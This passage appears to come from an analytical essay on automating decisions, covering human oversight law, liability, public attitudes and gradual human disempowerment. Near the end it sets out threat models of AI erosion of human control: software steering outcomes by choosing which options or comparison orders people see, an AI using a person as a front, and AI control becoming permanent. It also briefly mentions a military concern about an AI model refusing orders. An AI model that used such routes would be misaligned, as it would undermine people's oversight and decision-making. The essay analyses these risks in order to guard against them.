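In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, this slows growth a great deal. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines have taken over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because it relied on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year.

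Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks. He expects the large rewards for removing a bottleneck to draw innovation towards it. Jones and Tonetti's account of the past partly supports him, since they assume that firms automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. If a bottleneck raises the pay of the people in it, firms would target their tasks next.

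The last tasks left to people may be automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that even in an economy that ends up fully automated, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. If that share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to think that judgment will be among the last tasks to go. A person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

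A task can be a bottleneck without involving any decision. If robots turn out to be harder to build than software with good judgment, the last human work in the economy might be physical work, such as carrying parcels up the stairs. A courier would then be well paid and hard to replace, but software would choose her contracts, her route and the terms of her loan.

### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

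*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument five months later. A new capability affects society only after developers turn a model into a product, users learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step can only go so fast, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later steps. American air traffic control, for example, still runs partly on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Many of the limits on AI are therefore outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving itself.

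Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to a technology from use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. In 2024 about 12 per cent of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think that malpractice suits, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices will keep doctors from handing over the diagnosis itself. The figures are old by the standards of AI, but the obstacles are mostly legal and organisational, and a better model would not remove them.

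Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified the thesis more openly. In September 2025 they wrote that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that researchers should take the possibility seriously and that the framework holds "unless and until" it happens. He still thought that no laboratory result would suddenly put everybody out of work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, the two have also acknowledged that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to reform itself. Their case against drastic controls on AI therefore rests on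 better defences.

Critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with the past. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives asking AI systems for the answer to most or all of their big decisions. The post argues that human control of that kind would hardly be normal. Such a chief executive might resemble the bank's credit committee, which kept its authority but stopped reading the recommendations.

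Slow adoption is compatible with the argument that people will gradually leave most decisions. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the main effects over decades, not months or years, and the argument doesn't depend on a faster pace. Delay gives people time to write laws and find out which checks are worth keeping, but they have to use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents the normal-technology thesis as a recommendation as much as a forecast.

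Institutions can also move quickly. Robodebt went national the year after its first tests. The agency already had the data, needed nobody's cooperation and expected to save money. Slow adoption protects people best where many parties have to agree to a change, as in a hospital, and much less where a single office can make it.

### What European and Californian law requires

A law can keep people in a decision even if firms would rather remove them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of a loan.

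The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If the woman with the van lived in Dublin, Article 22 might allow her bank to refuse her automatically, and an employee might look at her case only afterwards, if she demanded it.

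Wilson and colleagues see the word "solely" as the main weakness in this protection. If the bank pays a clerk to click on each refusal, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, and the applicant would lose the protection even though nothing else had changed. Britain's data protection authority has tried to close this gap by insisting that human input be "meaningful", and the Amsterdam court found that Uber's reviews of its drivers were only symbolic. But someone has to bring a case, and an applicant who believes that an employee refused her has little reason to do so.

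Article 14 of the EU's AI Act works from the other direction, by regulating the system instead of giving a right to the person affected. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
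- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions resemble those that researchers set for effective oversight, and they demand much more than having someone present. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk and to the system's autonomy, so having someone on the loop may be enough. The clearest exception is the identification of people from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

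Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025. Organisations there may now automate most serious decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request.

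California has moved towards more protection, at least for employees. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. The state's 2026 law deals with firing by AI alone. Any rule of this kind faces the same difficulty as Article 22, because an employer can have a manager sign the dismissal. The vetoed bill partly addressed this by requiring the reviewer to gather other information, since a reviewer who has only the software's output can do little except agree with it.

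### Can a duty to have human oversight do harm?

The researcher Ben Green thinks that such rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software that governments use. He found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do this job. If people can't, the rules don't protect the public. An agency can also use such a rule to justify buying a flawed system, by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and can then blame that person for the ones that get through. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

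The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to help people sue over damage caused by AI, but according to Wilson and colleagues it left out systems in which a human played a role. A firm could have reduced its legal risk by saying its system had a human in the loop, without saying what the human did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Experiments on human review support Green's doubts about people's ability, but defenders of oversight rules can reply that most of these experiments test people with no training or feedback. Article 14 at least requires competent overseers who know about automation bias. A legal duty also gives courts something to enforce. Uber's drivers, for example, could challenge their dismissals because the law made the quality of the human review matter. Without the duty, an agency might buy the same flawed system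 and employ nobody to watch it. The government launched Robodebt even though it had no human check to serve as an excuse.

The strength of this reply depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. If it would have bought the system regardless, even a weak reviewer may help a few people. If the promise of a reviewer persuaded a doubtful minister or judge to allow the system, the rule has done harm. Green's remedy, which covers both cases, would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

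That remedy wouldn't necessarily keep people in decisions. An agency that tested its reviewers honestly might find that they make a good system worse, and Green's test would then count against using them. Article 22, by contrast, has no exception for accurate software, so a bank can't escape it by proving that its model makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Accurate software could still weaken Article 22 by making lawmakers who see people as a source of delay and error more willing to grant exceptions.

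### Who pays, and who takes the blame

Liability gives organisations a financial reason to keep people in the decision, because somebody usually has to pay for a bad decision and a machine can't. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

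That ruling put the cost on the firm that used the software. In American medicine the cost usually falls on the doctor, who can face a malpractice suit for following bad advice from a program. The developer may also pay. The company that makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, for example, carries malpractice insurance for it. New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and make its producer liable for damage from defects, even without proof of carelessness. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

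As software improves, even a firm that bears the whole cost of its errors has less reason to pay for a human check, and liability may start to discourage one. Suppose a hospital's software is right 99 times in 100 and its doctors, when they overrule it, are wrong more often than right. A patient injured after a doctor overruled the software could ask why the hospital allowed it. Insurers might then charge more to cover a doctor who overrules the software than one who doesn't.

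A less respectable reason to keep a person in the decision is to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that the Straits Times column quotes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, a human operator can similarly absorb the legal and moral blame, which protects the system or its maker. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by design.

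In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, was supposed to step in, but investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They blamed her inattention, and also Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the system. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

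Vasquez did neglect her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works, and she alone faced prosecution. A firm that wants someone to absorb blame doesn't need that person to be effective, and may even prefer a cheap reviewer who approves everything. The need for someone to blame therefore keeps people formally in the loop without increasing their influence, which produces the nominal oversight that Green worries about.

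### When people want a human to decide

Customers and voters may insist that a human make the decision, however capable the machine is. The Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7 per cent favoured it. In another Pew survey that year, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

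Experiments suggest that people's willingness to rely on a machine depends on the decision and on what they know about the machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) helps to reconcile the two findings. People trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, and more when the researchers described the same task as one for measurement and numbers.

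If people dislike automated decisions because they have seen machines make mistakes, that dislike should fade as machines make fewer. Passengers in American cities already buy hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week, though they could have called a human driver. The dislike may persist for moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked about decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People preferred a human even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought a machine couldn't fully think or feel. Most of them had never talked with a program that seemed to do both. Talking with current chatbots may have changed their minds, so the study needs repeating.

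People want a human judge partly because they want to be heard and to get an explanation, and a machine may be able to supply some of this. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans thought a procedure with a human judge fairer than the same procedure with an AI judge. The gap narrowed when people could speak at a hearing and when the AI gave reasons they could follow.

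A small amount of control may also satisfy people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Those participants were much more willing to use the algorithm, and it hardly mattered whether they could change the forecasts a lot or only slightly. This gives firms a cheap way to make automation acceptable. A bank could let applicants choose between two repayment dates, or let its officers move a score by two points, and both groups might feel more in control than they are.

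People also can act on their preferences only when they have a choice. A bank customer who wants to talk to a loan officer can pay a little more at a bank that still has one. Someone claiming benefits, or applying for a job at a firm that automatically filters every application, can't take their case elsewhere. Their preference matters only if enough voters share it to change the law.

### Against a perfect machine

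Suppose the bank could buy software that always makes the choice the bank would make if it had all the facts, instantly and at no cost. Most of these forces would then disappear. A hard-working officer would have no gaps to fill, so the bank would have no reason to motivate him by giving him the final say. This decision would no longer have a bottleneck, though people might remain scarce for other work. The bank would have no errors to pay for or blame on a reviewer. Slow institutions would delay the purchase, possibly for decades, until they had no reason left to wait.

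A legal right to a human decider, or a preference for one, could survive even if machines made fewer mistakes, because neither has to depend on accuracy. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for about twenty years, yet people still pay to watch humans play, because they want to see what a person can do. Some patients may want a doctor to tell them that treatment should stop, and some defendants may want a judge who could have been in their place, even if a machine would have made the same decision. We can't learn from surveys how many would still insist on a human if the machine were free and the human expensive.

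The bank's perfect software would also serve only the bank's interests. In Athey and colleagues' model, a perfect AI always picks the option that pays the principal most, and here the principal is the bank. If refusing every self-employed applicant earned the bank slightly more, the software would refuse them all without making a mistake. The woman with the van would have reason to want someone else in the process who could object, such as a court, a regulator or an official with different instructions. Better software would not remove that conflict of interest. For decisions that belong to a whole society, people may also need to take part for the result to count as theirs.

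These surviving forces all depend on people insisting on them. A law lasts as long as voters and legislators defend it, and a preference counts as long as people can withhold their money, work or votes. The bank had its own reasons to keep the officer when the machine was worse than he was, but with a perfect machine he stays only if people outside the bank have enough power to make it keep him.

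## What a society loses or gains when people no longer decide

Most people have some power over institutions partly because those institutions need them. Employers need their work, governments need their taxes, and armies need recruits. If machines took over the decisions and most other work, people could lose much of this power even if every decision was accurate.

### Why institutions serve people

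Kulveit and colleagues think that deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, may matter less than **implicit alignment**, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation.

Farmers, drivers and baristas get a cup of coffee to a customer because she pays for it, whether or not they care about her. She can pay mainly because someone pays her for her own work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, so a business sector that ignored what people want would lose most of its market.

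Governments also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed things from their subjects. A state that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants motivated soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, because it needs living people to spread it. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on would not have that limit.

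Being needed is weak protection on its own. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet were able to treat them appallingly because those people could not withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed atrocities while relying on people for everything. They claim only that this reliance limits how far such harm can go, since a system that fails to keep its people alive eventually collapses.

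### From a tax on AI profits to a weaker vote

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, with £80 billion coming from people's wages and spending and £20 billion from company profits. A strike that halves wages and spending for a year costs the government £40 billion. AI systems then take over most work. Wages shrink, profits grow, and the government now raises £10 billion from people and £90 billion from companies that run on AI. The same strike now costs the government £5 billion, and the AI systems keep working through it.

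The government also has less reason to invest in people. A school used to pay for itself partly through the taxes of its former pupils, but a new data centre now brings in more tax revenue. If ministers want to cut schools or put off an election, they have less to fear from the people who object.

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, could solve one problem by making another worse. People who used to fund the state would depend on payments from it, giving it economic leverage over them. Their incomes would be safe only as long as the government chose to support them, and it would have fewer reasons to do so.

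A government that loses the public's consent can still rule by force if its police and soldiers obey, but they have families among the public and may refuse. With automated surveillance and weapons, a government would need fewer police and soldiers, and might break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

The weakest link in the argument is probably the one between revenue and representation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument overall in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but doubts that this link is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's complaint, in the 2012 American presidential campaign, about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax. They could still vote, and Romney lost. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have influence because they can stop work or rebel. Pensioners are a harder case for both explanations. They do little paid work and rarely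 riot, yet governments court them because they vote in large numbers. But their countries still need their children's work, and most voters expect to be pensioners one day.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

**Relative disempowerment** is one of two degrees of loss that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. People stay well off, and may even get richer, while their share of influence falls. Suppose total spending in an economy is £100, of which consumers spend £70. If total spending grows tenfold while theirs doubles, they spend £140, but their share falls from 70 to 14 per cent. AI-run businesses buying from each other account for much of the rest. In politics, people might enjoy lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while elected politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

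Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help their artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

Under **absolute disempowerment**, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only people buy. Some goods, such as entertainment, could still be almost free.

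Kulveit and colleagues call even the relative kind an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they value. Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept it, but would still have to ask what would keep it from turning into the absolute kind, since people with 14 per cent of the spending would be poorly placed to prevent that.

A society can have little influence without being permanently disempowered in the sense used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. A country under a brief military occupation has little influence today but may have good prospects. A comfortable population that still gets its way in votes, but can't feed itself without the machines, may have influence today but poor prospects.

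### Are ownership, votes and law enough?

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asked when humans were ever in control. He added that a single person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else acting together, yet societies rarely unite against harmless individuals, because collusion is difficult. He thought collusion would be difficult for AI systems too, and that those in China and America were unlikely to collude much with each other. He therefore considered lasting checks and balances more likely than a joint victory of the machines.

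Mowshowitz replies that nobody has to collude. He grants that no single group was ever in charge, but says events still roughly followed human wishes because the people making decisions wanted things for themselves and could replace a system that failed them badly enough. He adds that competition among humans does not help monkeys. He also reads Cowen as assuming that people will control AI systems because they own them, but he expects competition to push owners into letting their systems act independently.

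Ownership is still a serious answer to Kulveit and colleagues. Shareholders receive dividends without working, so if everyone held shares in the companies that ran on AI, everyone would have an income that did not depend on being useful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives two historical reasons for doubt. English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads.

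The same history can be read more cheerfully, since the aristocracy lost its relative position while almost everybody, including later aristocrats, came to live longer and better. But the influence aristocrats lost went to other people, who wanted food, houses and schools of their own. People disagree about whether AI-run businesses would produce those things for people who no longer mattered to them.

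States that depend on oil or minerals are the closest thing to a test of whether governments ignore citizens more when they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues point to these "rentier states", whose governments rely less on taxing citizens and so have more freedom to ignore them. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that big oil exporters tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic. Norway had been a democracy for decades before companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it remained one. Botswana, which depends largely on diamonds, has held regular elections since 1966.

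These cases suggest that strong courts and elections can survive a change in where the state's money comes from, particularly if they are in place beforehand. They don't test the whole argument, because Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Qatar is a closer test in one respect, because foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work. These workers have no vote in national politics, even though the country depends on them. Qatar's citizens also have little political say, but they get generous benefits even though the country depends much less on their work.

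If people stopped being needed altogether, ownership, votes and law would have to support one another. Courts protect property, owners pay for campaigns, and voters choose the people who appoint judges. That arrangement could last. The rights of people who can't work have lasted in many countries, but they depend on other people who care about those who can't work and have power of their own.

### Counting who can settle a decision

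If people can lose influence while their lives improve, someone has to measure that influence directly. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to do so in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They draw on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The theory's best-known result is that no procedure for ranking the options from those preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*).

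Moon and Boudreaux's model centers on the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote which homeless family gets an empty council house. Any three members who agree can decide the outcome, and there are ten such groups of three. The town then replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

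| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a group of five that decides by majority, three people can still outvote two AI members if they all agree. With three AI members, the AI members have a majority and can decide without the people. But the first replacement already removes six of the ten possible all-human majorities of three, at a point when people still have four of the five votes and nobody is likely to worry.

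Three people on a panel with two AI members have less control than their majority suggests. If both AI members run on the same model and always vote together, they lose only when all three people vote against them. If the people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members win seven times in eight.

Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of change AI enfranchisement, one of three pathways in their model. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the town cut the committee from five people to one, a minimal coalition would shrink from three members to one, but that member would still be human. In the table above, a minimal coalition always has three members, so someone who measured only its size would miss the change entirely.

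The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people choose from. Suppose ten families need the house, and software shows the committee only two of them. All five committee members are human and all ten coalitions are intact, but they can choose between the families in only one of the 45 possible pairs. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three pathways, because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

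Software could control the result without hiding anything, simply by choosing the order in which the committee compares the families. Suppose two members prefer family A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and one prefers C to A and A to B. A then beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the committee compares A and B first and then puts the winner against C, family C gets the house. If it starts with B and C, family A gets it, and if it starts with A and C, family B does.

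### The terminal state

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. On the housing committee, that would happen if one AI member settled every case, or if the rules gave the same three members the final decision in every case. Nobody outside that coalition could then affect any result by joining with others.

That description is incomplete without a measure of who belongs to the coalition. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors, yet every juror still has a say. A country whose dictator commands a loyal army of machines would also have only one, consisting of the dictator alone.

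Counting the humans in coalitions doesn't show how power is spread among them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that gives priority to the least powerful people. Adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. A country ruled by a dictator therefore scores very low.

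Boudreaux gives several reasons why a terminal state with AI systems in control might be permanent. The systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. None of this follows from counting coalitions, since a town could find that its software settles every housing case and vote the next week to bring people back, provided the council is still human.

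The model also handles influence outside the vote poorly. Three people who always follow the software's recommendation still count as an all-human majority. An AI member that votes exactly as a tenant told it to counts as AI, even though it is acting for a human. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles. His team is developing "agency audits" to assess each new AI model's effect on human decision-making.

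### How many people should a decision need?

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each level would depend on what makes a decision legitimate in that field and how easily people could reverse it.

A minimum number of human members on the housing committee could serve at least two purposes. The town might want to ensure that no family gets a house without at least one human vote. One person among four AI members would satisfy that rule. She could block any approval, but she could never get a house for a family that the AI members had rejected. Or the town might want people to be able to decide by themselves, which takes a majority of at least three. A veto suits decisions where the danger is in acting, such as a military strike, but it does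 little for someone waiting for a benefit payment, who is harmed if nothing happens.

Either rule guarantees that people are present, but not that they decide. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike would satisfy a requirement for human participation. Mowshowitz adds that an AI system could recruit a person to act as its front. He also argues that a reviewer who understands little and slows everything down will expect to lose her job if she argues. A minimum would also cost money, so competing organisations would have to adopt it together.

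Moon and Boudreaux also suggest, perhaps more usefully, that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which means keeping the necessary expertise and procedures. The town could switch off its software for a week each year and see whether its staff could still house people. Unlike a count of committee seats, this would test people's ability to decide.

### What the person on the other side loses

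Suppose the woman with the van hurts her back and claims a disability benefit. She returns the form two days late because she was in hospital, and software refuses the claim. The software has applied the rules correctly, since she missed the deadline.

A person refused by an agency's automated system might first want to know who made the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, observes that automation disperses responsibility, because nobody in particular seems to have made the decision. The agency can pay her compensation for a mistake without anyone having to explain why it refused her. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt could question ministers and officials in public about what they had known, because people had designed and defended the scheme. If AI systems had proposed it, drafted the legal advice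 and approved the letters, the commission would have had fewer people to question.

She also loses the chance to be heard. The textbook chapter describes an assessment of a disabled person who needed a carer. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none, because the person was an amputee and had no feet. The assessor could see this, but the form had nowhere to record it. A program built on a language model could read a note that said "both feet amputated", so this failure belongs mainly to older software. But people need to be heard in other cases too. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years on the evidence of faulty accounting software. Each of them could have been told that the system was accurate. The assumption that a machine decides well needs a basis, and complaints from the people it affects are among the best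 evidence against it.

A sympathetic official might accept a claim form that arrives two days late because the claimant was in hospital. Discretion is the freedom to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose, and the deadline exists to keep claims moving, which a two-day delay hardly affects. Mercy goes further and means treating someone better than either the rule or its purpose requires. The agency could program an exception for people in hospital, but somebody has to think of each exception in advance, and the list may not cover a claimant whose house burned down. A good enough AI system might recognise both cases without a list. Some people would call that mercy, while others think mercy has to come from someone who could have been in the claimant's place.

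An official who is free to make exceptions can also make them unfairly. He can accept one claimant's late form because he feels sorry for her and reject another's because he dislikes the man's accent. Claimants whom officials tend to like therefore have more to lose from automation than those whom officials tend to distrust.

### Officials who can refuse

People who carry out decisions can also refuse to do so. When hardliners in the Soviet government attempted a coup in August 1991, members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues count this kind of refusal as one of the main ties between governments and the people they rule.

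Refusal is powerful because a large operation needs many people. If an illegal order requires 100 officials and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one will is more than 99 per cent, assuming they decide independently. If 100 copies of one AI model do the same work and all respond alike, the chance is still 5 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so the figure for people is lower, and a single refusal may achieve nothing.

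People can also fail to refuse orders when refusal matters most. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that massacred Jews in Poland in 1942. Before the massacre, the commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at that point. Officials also sometimes refuse orders that they ought to follow. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry.

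Engineers can build a machine to refuse some orders, which is partly what the Pentagon feared about Claude. Such a machine might refuse more reliably than the men in Browning's battalion did. But the developer, or whoever controls the developer, would decide what every copy refuses and could change that with an update, whereas a general who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or frighten them one by one.

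### What people gain

Many people have more to fear from officials than from software. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Applicants did not choose their judge. Even a mediocre program would have removed this difference between judges, although it might have refused nearly everyone.

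*When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman distinguish two kinds of arbitrary decision. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply a rule inconsistently, which makes the outcome a lottery, or because the rule has no good reason behind it. Automation removes the inconsistency but doesn't fix a pointless rule. A coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes is still deciding arbitrarily, however consistently he does it.

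The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that nearly 110,000 Americans had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Some would have lost their appeals, and most would probably have died anyway, but those with good claims spent their last months without money they were legally owed. An accurate decision within a minute would have helped them more than a careful hearing after two years.

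Automation can also reduce corruption. The government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced cards that identify people by their fingerprints to pay pensions and public works wages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested the cards in a randomised rollout that covered about 19 million people. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that payments arrived faster and that the share of the works money that disappeared on the way fell by about 40 per cent. The system automated a step that dishonest officials had exploited, but not the decision itself.

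A later reform in another Indian state, Jharkhand, had worse results. The government there made fingerprint checks compulsory for people collecting subsidised food. The same economists found no fall in theft on average, while people who had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10 per cent of their benefits. The better system, in Andhra Pradesh, had let officials make exceptions and pay people whose cards or fingerprints didn't work.

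AI could also help people who have never had much influence. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents can let individuals do more for themselves, though the benefit depends on who gets them. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could send an agent to argue with her landlord, but the landlord may have a better one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* makes a similar case for voters. Some American ballots ask about so many proposals that few people read the voter guides, and an assistant that knew a voter's views could tell her which proposals mattered to her. This depends, in the article's words, on "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds'".

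Kulveit and colleagues concede many of these gains, noting that AI officials, if governments can control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy their superiors out of conviction. A citizen facing a corrupt clerk would welcome such officials, but their obedience would remove one of her last protections if the government itself turned against her.

Greater accuracy may also have a downside. An article from MIT describes a model in which people learn less for themselves as AI gives them better answers. Their learning also adds to a common stock of knowledge, which shrinks when they stop. In the model, moderately accurate AI benefits people on balance, but very accurate AI can harm them because the lost knowledge outweighs the better answers. This result is theoretical and assumes that AI does not replenish the common stock itself. If it is right, people might also become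 worse at judging whether automated decisions still serve their interests.

### When is a delegated decision still legitimate?

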